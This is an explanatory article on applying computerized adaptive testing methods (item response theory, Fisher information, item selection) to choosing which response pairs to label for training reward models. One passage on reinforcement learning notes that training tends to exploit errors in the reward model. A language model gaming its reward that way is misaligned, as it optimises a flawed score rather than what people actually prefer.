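# Choosing comparisons for human feedback with the methods of computerized adaptive testing

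## How adaptive tests and reward models work

In computerized adaptive testing, a computer chooses each question based on the person's answers so far. The next question tends to be harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one, so people spend most of the test on questions they might plausibly get right or wrong. The method dates from the 1970s. Its main attraction is that it reaches a given precision with fewer questions than a test that asks everyone the same ones.

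Developers of language models face a similar choice. To find out which responses people prefer, they show someone two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts these preferences, and they use the scores to train the language model. Every judgment costs money, and there are far more possible pairs than anyone can afford to have judged. How much adaptive testing can help developers choose pairs depends on how similar the two procedures are, and at least their formulas are very similar.

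### The cycle of an adaptive test

In testing, a question is called an item, and the computer chooses items from an item bank. The test estimates a latent trait, written θ (theta), which is a quantity that can't be observed directly, such as arithmetic ability or knowledge of nursing. The scale is usually set so that the average test taker is at 0 and about 95% of people are between −2 and 2.

*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018), a review for exam developers, describes three processes that repeat for every item. The computer first estimates θ from all the answers so far. It then checks whether a stopping rule ends the test. If not, it selects and presents a new item.

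Most tests begin by treating everyone as average because there are no answers yet to estimate ability from. The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which the US military uses to decide who may enlist and in which jobs, starts every examinee at θ = 0. After each item, it updates the estimate with a Bayesian procedure, which combines the answers with a prior assumption about how ability varies in the population. The main alternative, maximum likelihood estimation, picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Test developers often prefer it because it does not pull estimates toward the average, but Han points out that it fails when the answers are all right or all wrong. After a single correct answer, for example, the θ that makes that answer most probable is infinite. Some programs therefore begin with a Bayesian method and switch to maximum likelihood later.

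Stopping rules depend on the purpose of the test. Many programs fix the number of items. Others stop when the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, falls below a target. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, has to produce a pass or a fail, so its rule is based on the passing standard. According to the *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) from NCSBN, the council of state boards that owns the exam, candidates answer between 85 and 150 items. After the minimum, the exam ends as soon as the computer can determine with 95% certainty that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. Candidates very close to the standard continue to the maximum unless they run out of time, and their final ability estimate determines whether they pass.

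Selecting the next item has three parts. Content balancing gives everyone the same mix of subjects, even though the difficulty of their items differs. A selection criterion then ranks the eligible items, usually by how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate of θ. Exposure control, which comes last in most programs, adds randomness or limits so that the same few items do not appear in too many tests and leak to future candidates. The nursing exam does all three. Between 15% and 21% of the items for registered nurses must concern the management of care, with similar ranges for the other subjects. Within the subject that is due, the computer looks for an item that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. It also excludes items that a repeat candidate saw on an earlier attempt.

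Adaptive testing works only if the difficulty of each item is known beforehand. NCSBN determines it by placing new, unscored items among the scored ones and collecting answers from a large sample of candidates. An item counts toward a candidate's score only after it has met NCSBN's statistical standards. Han warns that an exam with fewer than 100 takers a year may never build a usable item bank.

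Adaptive tests are common where many people take the same exam throughout the year. The nursing exam became adaptive in April 1994 and is now given only in that format. National Registry of EMTs' *About the Examinations* lists adaptive exams for emergency medical responders, emergency medical technicians and paramedics, though the exam for advanced technicians has a fixed form. The computerized ASVAB is shorter and more precise than its paper counterpart. However, the Maryland Department of Health (2016) notified candidates that the national licensing exam for pharmacists would change from adaptive to pre-assembled, and *Examination Format*, from NABP, the association of pharmacy boards that owns the exam, describes a fixed form of 225 questions. Han notes that when the only output is a pass or a fail, a fixed test with its items concentrated around the passing score can be statistically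 more efficient than an adaptive one.

### The models behind the estimate

To compare people who answered different items, the computer needs a rule that connects ability to the chance of a correct answer. Item response theory supplies such rules. The two-parameter logistic model gives the chance that a person at level θ answers an item correctly as

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the level of θ at which a person answers correctly half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that level. For example, on an item of average difficulty (b = 0) with a = 1.5, a person at θ = −1 succeeds 18% of the time and a person at θ = 1 succeeds 82% of the time. On an item of the same difficulty with a = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so an answer to the first item distinguishes the two people much better.

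Han multiplies a by a constant of 1.702, which only changes the numerical value of a. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the constant out, as the formula above does. It also gives the three-parameter model used by the military test, which adds the chance that someone with very low ability guesses the answer. In this model, a person at θ = b no longer has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 62.5% on an item where a pure guess succeeds 25% of the time.

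If every item has the same discrimination, a does no work in telling items apart, and one can choose the units of the scale so that a = 1. What remains is the Rasch model:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer now depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The unit of this difference is the logit, which NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, a short guide to the nursing exam, uses to express the gap between candidates and items. A person whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time. At two logits the figure is 88%, and at three it is 95%.

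Two steps of a test under this model illustrate the cycle. Suppose the computer's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its estimate is the most probable value of θ. The first item has difficulty 0, and the person gets it right, so the estimate rises from 0 to 0.40. The computer then gives an item with difficulty 0.40, the person gets it wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.07. It stays above 0 because failing a somewhat hard item is weaker evidence of low ability than passing an average item is of high ability.

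### Fisher information

To choose items well, the computer needs to predict how useful an answer will be before it has the answer. Fisher information is the standard measure. For one item it is

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / (P(θ)(1 − P(θ)))

where P′(θ) is the slope of the curve, that is, how fast the chance of success changes with ability. The denominator is the variance of the answer, which acts as noise. An item is informative when a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, relative to that noise. In the two-parameter model the slope equals a·P(θ)(1 − P(θ)), and the formula shrinks to

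I(θ) = a² P(θ)(1 − P(θ))

On the earlier item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a person at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of success, so the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. A person at θ = 2 has a 95% chance of success, and the information drops to 2.25 × 0.953 × 0.047, or 0.10. The item therefore gives more than five times as much information about the first person as about the second.

Information adds up across items, and with enough items the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Sixteen items like this one give a total of 9 for the average person, and a standard error of about 0.33. Measuring the person at θ = 2 equally well would take 89 such items. An adaptive test needs fewer because it searches for items with difficulty near 2 for that person.

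θ is unknown when the computer selects an item, so the computer calculates the information at its current estimate of θ. If that estimate is poor, any method that uses the formula will give a poor prediction of how informative an answer will be.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model produces text in response to a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole conversation. For many prompts, no program can check whether the response is good, and writing an ideal response is slow and difficult. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write one. Developers have therefore built their data collection around such choices.

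For each prompt in a set, one or more language models generate at least two responses, and a person, the annotator, reads a pair and indicates which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgments. A user asked for the name of the South African president. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check for recent changes. The annotator preferred the second response. Many interfaces also record the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce it to a simple choice before training. The preferred response may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

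From these choices developers train the reward model. They usually start with an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

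This is the Rasch model with different labels. Response A's score replaces the person's ability, and response B's score replaces the item's difficulty. A Rasch test can be thought of as a series of contests between a person and the items, where each wrong answer counts as a win for the item. If A scores one point higher than B, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, just as a person whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly.

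Developers train a reward model by adjusting its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. They do this by maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities of those choices. For example, if the model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, it predicts that the annotator will pick A with probability 0.73. If the annotator does pick A, the comparison adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum. A choice of B would add log 0.27, or −1.31, and training would adjust the two scores nearly three times as strongly. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own, and adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

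The parallel with testing extends to Fisher information, with a complication. A test of one trait has a single unknown, θ. A reward model has to learn a long list of weights. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers with which a language model represents the prompt and response, and Liu and colleagues give the length of that list as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model. Subtracting one response's representation from the other's gives the feature difference, ΔΦ. The Fisher information of one comparison is then a matrix with a row and a column for every weight:

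I = p(1 − p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first response, and ΔΦᵀ is the same list of differences written as a row. The factor p(1 − p) is familiar from the two-parameter model, and it is largest when the outcome is a coin toss. The remaining part grows with the distance between the two representations, much as an item's information grows with a². But it also has a direction. A comparison between a long and a short response mostly informs the weights connected with length, and may add next to nothing about those connected with accuracy. Testing has a counterpart in exams that measure several traits at once, although a handful of traits is a long way from 4,096 weights. To rank comparisons, a developer has to boil the matrix down to one number, and there are several ways to do so.

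Once the reward model fits the judgments, developers freeze it. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its original version. Without this penalty, training tends to produce more and more responses that score well because of errors in the reward model. This makes the choice of comparisons more important, because a gap in the data may do little harm to the reward model's average accuracy but still cause errors that training exploits.

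Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, using direct preference optimization. This method makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption and needs the same kind of labels, so developers still have to choose which pairs to label.

### Why labels are scarce

Companies publish little about what they pay for preference data. Lambert, a researcher with experience buying it, gives one of the more specific public accounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Much of a preference dataset also loses value when the next model arrives, because developers want judgments on responses from the model they are training or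 its close relatives, and other models write differently. By contrast, a testing organization can use an item for years after paying to calibrate it.

The labels are noisy as well as expensive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, collected 972 judgments from people paid $14 an hour. It removed 151 for failed attention checks and similar problems, then excluded ties and slight preferences, which left 291 for its reward model. It excluded slight preferences because they were less consistent in a retest. Three days after the first session, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases overall, 74% where they had first called their preference strong, and 59% where they had called it slight.

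If an annotator picks the better response with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, two choices agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a difference in score of about 1.4. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with annotators who have real preferences and express them unreliably, although the calculation ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally hard. The figure also comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of at least ten points either way, and the responses drew on the participants' personal lives, where taste probably counts for more than in a question of fact. *TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data automatically, reports that different human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, a rate at which about one label in five would still change with the annotator.

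Many teams get around the shortage by letting language models do the judging. Whether these simulated annotators can replace people seems to depend on the task. In *TaP*, agreement between models and humans was close to 80% and in the best case reached 90%. The models also agreed with each other in more than 90% of cases, but they could still be consistently wrong about what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to the users' memories predicted their clear preferences only 60% of the time, not much better than chance. For tasks like this one, developers still need human judgments and have to ration them.

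A developer with 10,000 prompts who generates eight responses to each has 28 possible pairs per prompt, or 280,000 comparisons. If the budget covers 20,000 judgments, annotators can judge only one pair in 14, and the developer has to choose which ones. The developer could pick them at random. Or, like the computer in an adaptive test, the developer could choose in stages: buy a first batch of labels, see what the reward model has learned from them, and use that to pick the next batch.

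## Deciding what is being measured

An adaptive test estimates something about the person who answers the questions. When a developer buys comparisons, it is less obvious what the answers measure. If an annotator prefers a short response to a long one, the label is evidence about the annotator, who may like short responses in general. It is also evidence about the quality of the two responses and about how much weight the reward model should give to length. The developer has to choose which of these to estimate before applying adaptive testing methods, because a comparison that is informative about an annotator may be nearly useless for training a reward model.

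An invented project will serve as the example from here on. A developer is training a reward model for a general assistant and has 20,000 candidate comparisons. The budget covers 2,000 labels, which the developer buys in ten batches of 200 from 40 annotators. If the annotators share the work equally, each gives 50 labels, or five per batch. The prompts fall into four subjects, and the candidates follow the same mix:

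| Subject | Share of prompts | Candidate comparisons | Labels per batch at the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 8,000 | 80 |
| Coding | 30% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Factual questions | 20% | 4,000 | 40 |
| Medical questions | 10% | 2,000 | 20 |

### The annotator as the examinee

The most literal translation makes the annotator the examinee and each comparison an item. The latent trait is then the annotator's taste.

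Psychologists have built adaptive tests of this form. One is the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), which the US military gives to people who want to enlist. Applicants read pairs of statements and mark the one in each pair that is "more like me". An earlier Army questionnaire used rating scales instead, and when participants in research studies faked their answers, the scores predicted almost nothing about job performance. TAPAS makes faking harder by pairing statements that sound about equally good. One pair sets a dislike of sloppy people against a preference for informative documentaries, so the choice is evidence about two traits, orderliness and curiosity. *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation* (Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2023), an official report by the test's developers, reports that more than two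 million applicants had taken it.

The scoring model starts from the chance that a person would agree with each statement on its own, P_s for statement s and P_t for statement t. Preferring s then amounts to agreeing with s and disagreeing with t:

P(s preferred to t) = P_s(1 − P_t) / (P_s(1 − P_t) + (1 − P_s)P_t)

Someone who would agree with the first statement with probability 0.8 and with the second with probability 0.6 chooses the first with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by (1 − P_s)(1 − P_t) turns it into the Bradley-Terry model, where each statement's score is the log odds that this person would agree with it. The scores therefore differ from person to person, unlike in an ordinary reward model. TAPAS also assumes that people agree most with statements close to their own level, so a moderately tidy person may reject both a statement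 about living in chaos and one about labeling every drawer.

To prepare each set of new statements, the developers typically had 350 to 500 recruits rate their agreement on a four-point scale, and used the ratings to estimate each statement's properties. Another 30 to 50 recruits answered as if they were trying to impress the Army, which showed how desirable each statement sounds. Each trait ends up with a pool of 40 to 60 usable statements. During the test, the computer takes the two traits that are due next, forms permissible pairs from their pools, calculates how informative each pair would be given the current estimates of the person's traits, and presents one of the most informative. It updates the estimates after every choice.

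Drasgow and colleagues report that simulations in *Adaptive Testing With Multidimensional Pairwise Preference Items* (Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that an adaptive test can be about as precise as one with twice as many randomly selected items. This is encouraging for selecting comparisons adaptively, but simulated answers usually follow the same model that selects the items. With real applicants, the developers found that the model's fit to the data was "fair, but not excellent".

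Some recent reward models apply the same idea to the users of an assistant. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base scores, and only the weights differ between users. The base scores correspond to differences such as formal versus informal or concise versus elaborate. The researchers first learn the base scores from users who have judged the same pairs. They then keep those scores fixed and estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 adaptively chosen comparisons. With simulated annotators, 15 chosen comparisons gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, fitted each person's weights to 15 choices, and tested the result on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default in 67% of cases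 (confidence interval 57% to 77%).

*LoRe* (2025) has a similar design, in which a new user's weights are the only thing left to learn. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), Bose, Li and colleagues ask users directly about their preferences, such as the level of detail they want. Their system learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together, and then asks a new user five questions. In tests with simulated users, its responses matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for a questioning strategy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from what the system had learned beforehand, which is the equivalent of a calibrated item bank, while adaptive selection saved only about one question per user.

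Individual weights may not help much with ordinary preference data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divided each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and an individual part. The individual part gave no reliable benefit on either PRISM or Community Alignment, a larger collection of judgments from five countries. On Community Alignment, removing it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, fitting individual weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting them to 50 did no better than using the shared weights alone. The researchers also could not reproduce the accuracy published for *LoRe*, and learned from its authors that a preprocessing bug had affected the figures.

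A method that cannot detect individual tastes would produce the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. An artificial user's own weights predicted that user's choices about 40 points better than another user's weights did. When the researchers added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences, but it might miss differences that are weak or that the representation encodes in another form.

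The positive results of Shenfeld and colleagues are compatible with this. Their experiments on PRISM added labels from language models simulating users, which may have more distinct tastes than real people. Their study with real volunteers compared personalized responses with GPT-4o's default responses, not with responses tailored to a different volunteer, so some of the 67% could reflect preferences that most of the volunteers shared.

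In the invented project, treating the annotators as examinees would turn the 2,000 labels into 40 separate tests of 50 comparisons each. TAPAS's developers recommend at least ten pairs per trait, so each test would be long enough for about five traits. But the model's developer has little use for profiles of 40 contractors who may never use the assistant. Treating annotators as examinees makes sense when they are also the people the model will serve.

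### The response as the examinee

A developer can also ignore differences between annotators and treat each response as an examinee. The latent trait is then the response's quality, and the items are the responses it is compared with, so each response is both an examinee and an item. The earlier step from the Rasch model to the Bradley-Terry model used the same correspondence, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the Bradley-Terry model in the same way. Adaptive comparative judgement is also built on it. Judges compare pairs of student work, and each piece is paired with others of similar estimated quality.

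The paper gives a second derivation, which the psychologist David Andrich published in 1978. Suppose two candidates take the same pass-or-fail test under the Rasch model, and exactly one passes. The chance that it was the first depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the difficulty of the test cancels out. The same algebra turned the TAPAS formula into the Bradley-Terry model. When an annotator compares two responses, the annotator's strictness therefore doesn't affect the comparison, as long as the same standard is applied to both.

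Measuring responses one by one takes many labels. A comparison provides at most 0.25 Fisher information about a response's score, so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes at least 16 comparisons, even if the opponents' scores are already known. Each label involves two responses, so 2,000 labels give 4,000 appearances, enough to measure at most 250 responses this precisely. The 20,000 candidates would normally involve thousands of responses.

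Knowing the quality of those 250 would not be enough anyway, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has written yet, and a separate estimate for each existing response gives no information about new ones. The correspondence suits a fixed set of things to rank, such as student essays or a few dozen competing language models.

### The reward model's weights as the trait

To learn about future responses, the developer needs to estimate what makes responses good in general. A reward model encodes this in its weights. If we assume that the annotators share one set of weights, we can treat those weights as a multidimensional latent trait and each comparison as an item that measures some mixture of its dimensions.

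The mathematics matches that of a test of several traits. In such a test, θ is a list of traits, and each item has a list of discriminations, a, with one entry per trait. It also has an intercept, d, which sets how easy the item is overall. Writing σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a·θ + d)

where a·θ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the simplest reward model, the score of a response is r = β·Φ + c, where Φ is the response's representation, β is the list of weights and c is a constant. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

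P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·Φ_A + c − β·Φ_B − c) = σ(β·ΔΦ)

The constant cancels, leaving a test item with θ = β, a discrimination vector a equal to the feature difference ΔΦ, and an intercept d of zero. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this form to select comparisons for large reward models, taking Φ to be the output of the network just before its final layer and β to be the final layer's weights.

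Suppose responses differ in only two features, accuracy and length, and β = (1.5, 0.5), so annotators care about accuracy three times as much as length. If response A is one unit more accurate than B and one unit shorter, then ΔΦ = (1, −1), β·ΔΦ = 1, and A wins 73% of the time. Doubling both differences gives an item that measures the same mixture of weights but discriminates twice as strongly, and A then wins 88% of the time. If A is one unit more accurate but three units shorter, A's advantage in accuracy and B's in length cancel, and each response wins half the time.

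A zero intercept means that two responses with the same features should each win half the time, and that swapping A and B should turn a 73% chance into a 27% chance. A nonzero intercept that is the same for every comparison would mean that annotators favor whichever response they see first.

It also removes an option that designers of ordinary tests rely on, which is to write an item at any difficulty they need. Some preference models keep this option. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) places a user and a set of items at points in the same space and assumes that the user tends to prefer the closer item. If two dishes have spiciness 1 and 3, a user whose ideal is 2 is indifferent between them, so the comparison has a difficulty of 2. A comparison of dishes at 3 and 5 has a difficulty of 4. With a linear reward, both pairs test only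 whether more spice is better, and do so equally well. A prediction close to 50-50 can then arise because large differences offset each other, as in the example of accuracy and length, or because the responses hardly differ in any feature that the model represents. Annotators' choices reveal a lot about the weights in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

The models for individual users fit into the same framework. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same notation whether the weights belong to a single user or to everyone. When the shared weights are known and only a new user's deviation from them is unknown, the comparison regains an intercept, the difference in score under the shared weights. For example, if A scores 1 higher than B under the shared weights and the user's deviation lowers that difference by 1.5, the total is −0.5 and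 the user picks A 38% of the time.

A model that shares one set of weights across annotators cannot distinguish disagreement between them from noise. Suppose 24 of the 40 annotators always prefer the concise response to some prompt and the other 16 always prefer the detailed one. The model fits a score difference of 0.41 to this 60% majority, the same as if all 40 had a slight and unreliable preference for the concise response. The results of Eldagla and colleagues suggest that sharing weights may reduce accuracy only a little on large public datasets, but an average could still hide a minority with good reasons for its view, such as annotators with medical training.

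A reward model can also have far more dimensions than a test. Version 12 of TAPAS measures 17 traits with 170 scored pairs, or ten pairs per trait. Ten comparisons for each of 4,096 weights would come to 40,960, about 20 times the budget of the invented project. A developer can manage with fewer because the reward model only has to predict preferences well, which doesn't require a precise value for every weight. Many combinations of features barely vary among real responses, and a prior can keep the corresponding weights close to zero. With fewer comparisons, though, the developer can't expect to estimate each weight as precisely as a test measures each trait.

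For a general reward model, the shared weights are still the most useful thing to measure, and the selection methods in the following steps treat β as the trait. The "examinee" is then a hypothetical average annotator, and the 40 people's answers to 2,000 items together form that annotator's single test.

### What does not carry over

The formulas match those used in testing, but preference learning lacks much of the supporting work, most importantly calibration. TAPAS and the nursing exam use items whose properties the developers have already estimated from other people's answers. A developer collecting preference data can partly make up for this by calculating ΔΦ, which requires the two responses but no label. But ΔΦ describes how the model represents the responses, and nobody has checked whether it matches how annotators see them. Suppose two medical responses differ only in the recommended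 dose, and one dose is dangerous. If the model represents them almost identically, ΔΦ is close to zero and the comparison looks uninformative, even though it would expose a serious gap in the model.

Personalized reward models come closer to adaptive testing, because their developers learn the base scores from earlier users. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) replaces calibration with a language model's predictions of how a range of imagined people would answer each question. New questions then don't need to be tried on real respondents, but the method depends on whether the imagined people answer like real ones.

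Comparisons also have no correct answer. Adaptive selection can work without one, as it does in TAPAS, where the model uses only which statement the person chose. But surprising answers are harder to interpret. When a strong candidate fails an easy nursing item, the answer is wrong by definition, whereas an annotator who picks the response that the model scores much lower may have been careless, may hold a minority view, or may have noticed something that the model's score doesn't reflect. There is also no answer key for checking the finished reward model. If annotators pick the better response 80% of the time, a perfect reward model would agree with only 80% of their labels.

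A test's item bank stays the same for months or years, whereas reward model developers keep generating new candidates. Shen and colleagues' procedure starts each round with a new pool. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of a course text, notes that the set of items changes with new model versions and that people's tastes also drift. Most comparisons therefore receive at most one label and never build up a record of responses. A test developer can discover a confusing item in an unscored trial, but a reward model developer usually discovers a confusing prompt after paying for the label.

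Generating candidates also has the advantage that the developer can create the comparison they need instead of searching for it. Shenfeld and colleagues calculate which feature difference would most reduce uncertainty about a user. They then steer a language model to write two responses, shifted by half of that difference in opposite directions. TAPAS similarly forms new pairs during a test, but only from statements that recruits have already rated.

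If a developer retrains the whole reward model after each batch, the representation changes, so the same comparison gets a new ΔΦ and the old estimate of β no longer applies. A test rarely has this problem, because the meaning of θ stays fixed while someone takes it. In some models, the individual weights also have no fixed meaning. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one can mix the base scores together and reverse the mixing in the users' weights without changing any prediction.

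Testing organizations have a method for a milder version of this problem. The developers of TAPAS calibrated statements on different groups of recruits, and repeated five to seven statements per trait across questionnaires to put all the results on one scale. A reward model's developer can use a simpler method: keep the text of every labeled comparison and recalculate its features after each round of training. The labels remain useful, but the developer has to work out again how much information they contain. Freezing the representation and training only the final layer avoids the problem, but leaves any gaps in the representation unfixed.

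Finally, annotators work in parallel, so developers buy labels in batches, whereas an adaptive test can use each answer to choose the next item. In the invented project, the developer chooses all 200 comparisons in a batch from the same estimate of β, so it can adapt only nine times over 2,000 labels. The 200 comparisons that look best individually may also be near copies of each other, such as pairs that all contrast a long response with a short one. After the first few dozen labels, the rest would add little, so the developer has to judge the value of the batch as a whole.

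## Scoring how informative a comparison is

For each batch in the invented project, the developer has to pick 200 of 20,000 candidate comparisons without knowing how annotators will label them. Adaptive tests have the same problem, and in many of them the best item is one that the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For reward models, it is often a mistake to apply the same rule and choose the pairs in which each response has close to a 50% chance of being preferred, because the two responses may simply be almost the same.

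### Maximum information and difficulty matching

The best-known selection rule in testing is maximum information. The computer calculates the Fisher information of every eligible item at the current estimate of θ and presents the item with the highest value. In the two-parameter model this value is a²P(1 − P), so an item can be chosen because its difficulty suits the person or because it discriminates sharply.

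Difficulty matching presents the item whose difficulty b is closest to the estimate of θ and ignores the item's discrimination a. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and two items are available. The first has b = 0.5 and a = 1, so the person has a 50% chance of success and the information is 0.25. The second has b = 0 and a = 2, so the person has a 73% chance of success and the information is 4 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.79. Difficulty matching selects the first item, although the second is about three times as informative.

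Test developers sometimes accept this loss. Han reports that operational tests rarely use maximum information, because it keeps selecting the items with the highest discrimination. In one example, an item with a = 0.5 would never appear for anyone between θ = −3 and θ = 3, since some other item is always more informative.

Under the Rasch model, the two rules always agree. Every item has a = 1, so the information is just P(1 − P). It peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5 and falls as the item gets harder or easier, so the closest item is also the most informative. The peak is fairly flat. An item one logit too hard or too easy still gives 79% of the maximum, and an item two logits off gives 42%.

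The 50% rule therefore depends on the model, and it can fail in testing too. If people can guess, a correct answer to a hard item is weak evidence of ability. In the three-parameter model, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, an item is most informative for people who have about a 68% chance of answering it correctly.

### Selecting by the predicted outcome

The counterpart of difficulty matching for reward models is entropy sampling. The current reward model predicts the chance p that an annotator will prefer the first response, and the developer calculates the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is:

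H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain, so the 200 comparisons with the highest entropy are the 200 with p closest to 0.5.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, do the opposite and choose the comparisons with the largest predicted difference in score:

|r_A − r_B|

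Muldrew and colleagues reason from how strongly each label adjusts the model in training. That strength is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the predicted difference is 6, the strength is 0.0025 when the annotator agrees with the model and 0.9975 when they disagree. Muldrew and colleagues expect the model to be confidently wrong fairly often early in training, and these errors would occur in comparisons with large predicted differences.

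This argument holds only if the model is very wrong. A toss-up gives a strength of 0.5 whichever response the annotator picks. For a predicted difference of 6 to give a higher average, annotators would have to reject the predicted winner more than half the time. A better reason to choose large differences is that the responses usually differ more in their features, which also makes the adjustment larger. Shen and colleagues add that comparing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores can make sense when the aim is to find good responses rather than to predict every preference.

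Similar names in this literature can refer to different quantities. Shen and colleagues credit entropy sampling to Muldrew and colleagues, whose "predictive entropy" measures how varied the language model's responses to a prompt are, not how uncertain the outcome of a comparison is. Muldrew and colleagues use predictive entropy to shortlist prompts, and then choose the pairs with the largest predicted differences.

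### Why a near-tie can be uninformative

Entropy sampling and largest-difference selection both look only at the predicted outcome. The Fisher information of a comparison, p(1 − p)ΔΦΔΦᵀ, also depends on how the responses differ. Consider again a reward model with two features, accuracy and length, and suppose its current weights are β = (1, 0), so only accuracy counts. The developer has four candidates:

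| Comparison | ΔΦ | p | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small accuracy gap | (0.2, 0) | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.0099 about the accuracy weight |
| Medium accuracy gap | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 about the accuracy weight |
| Large accuracy gap | (6, 0) | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.089 about the accuracy weight |
| Length only | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 about the length weight |

Among the three pairs that differ in accuracy, the pair with the medium gap is the most informative. It is about 42 times as informative as the pair with the small gap, which entropy sampling favors, and nearly five times as informative as the pair with the large gap, which largest-difference selection favors.

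To see why, suppose the true accuracy weight is 2 instead of 1. For the small gap, p would rise from 0.55 to 0.60, and the developer would need hundreds of labels to detect the change. For the medium gap, p would rise from 0.88 to 0.98, so annotators would pick the less accurate response about one-sixth as often. For the large gap, they would pick the more accurate response practically every time with either weight.

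The best gap follows from a short calculation. Along one direction, write x for the predicted difference in score, βΔΦ. The information about β is then x²p(1 − p)/β². The factor x² grows with the gap, while p(1 − p) shrinks. Since the derivative of p(1 − p) with respect to x is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), the product peaks where

2x p(1 − p) + x² p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0

which simplifies to x(2p − 1) = 2. The solution is x ≈ 2.4, where p ≈ 0.92. The best comparison along one direction is therefore one that the predicted winner wins 92% of the time. There is no need to hit this figure exactly, since any gap between 1.5 and 3.5, or a p between 82% and 97%, gives at least three quarters of the maximum.

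The 50% rule holds when difficulty varies and discrimination is fixed, because a large item bank then allows an item's difficulty to be matched to the person without lowering its discrimination. The rule fails when the gap ΔΦ determines both difficulty and discrimination. Shrinking ΔΦ brings the outcome closer to 50-50 but also lowers discrimination, and once the predicted difference is below 2.4, the loss from lower discrimination is larger than the gain from a more even outcome.

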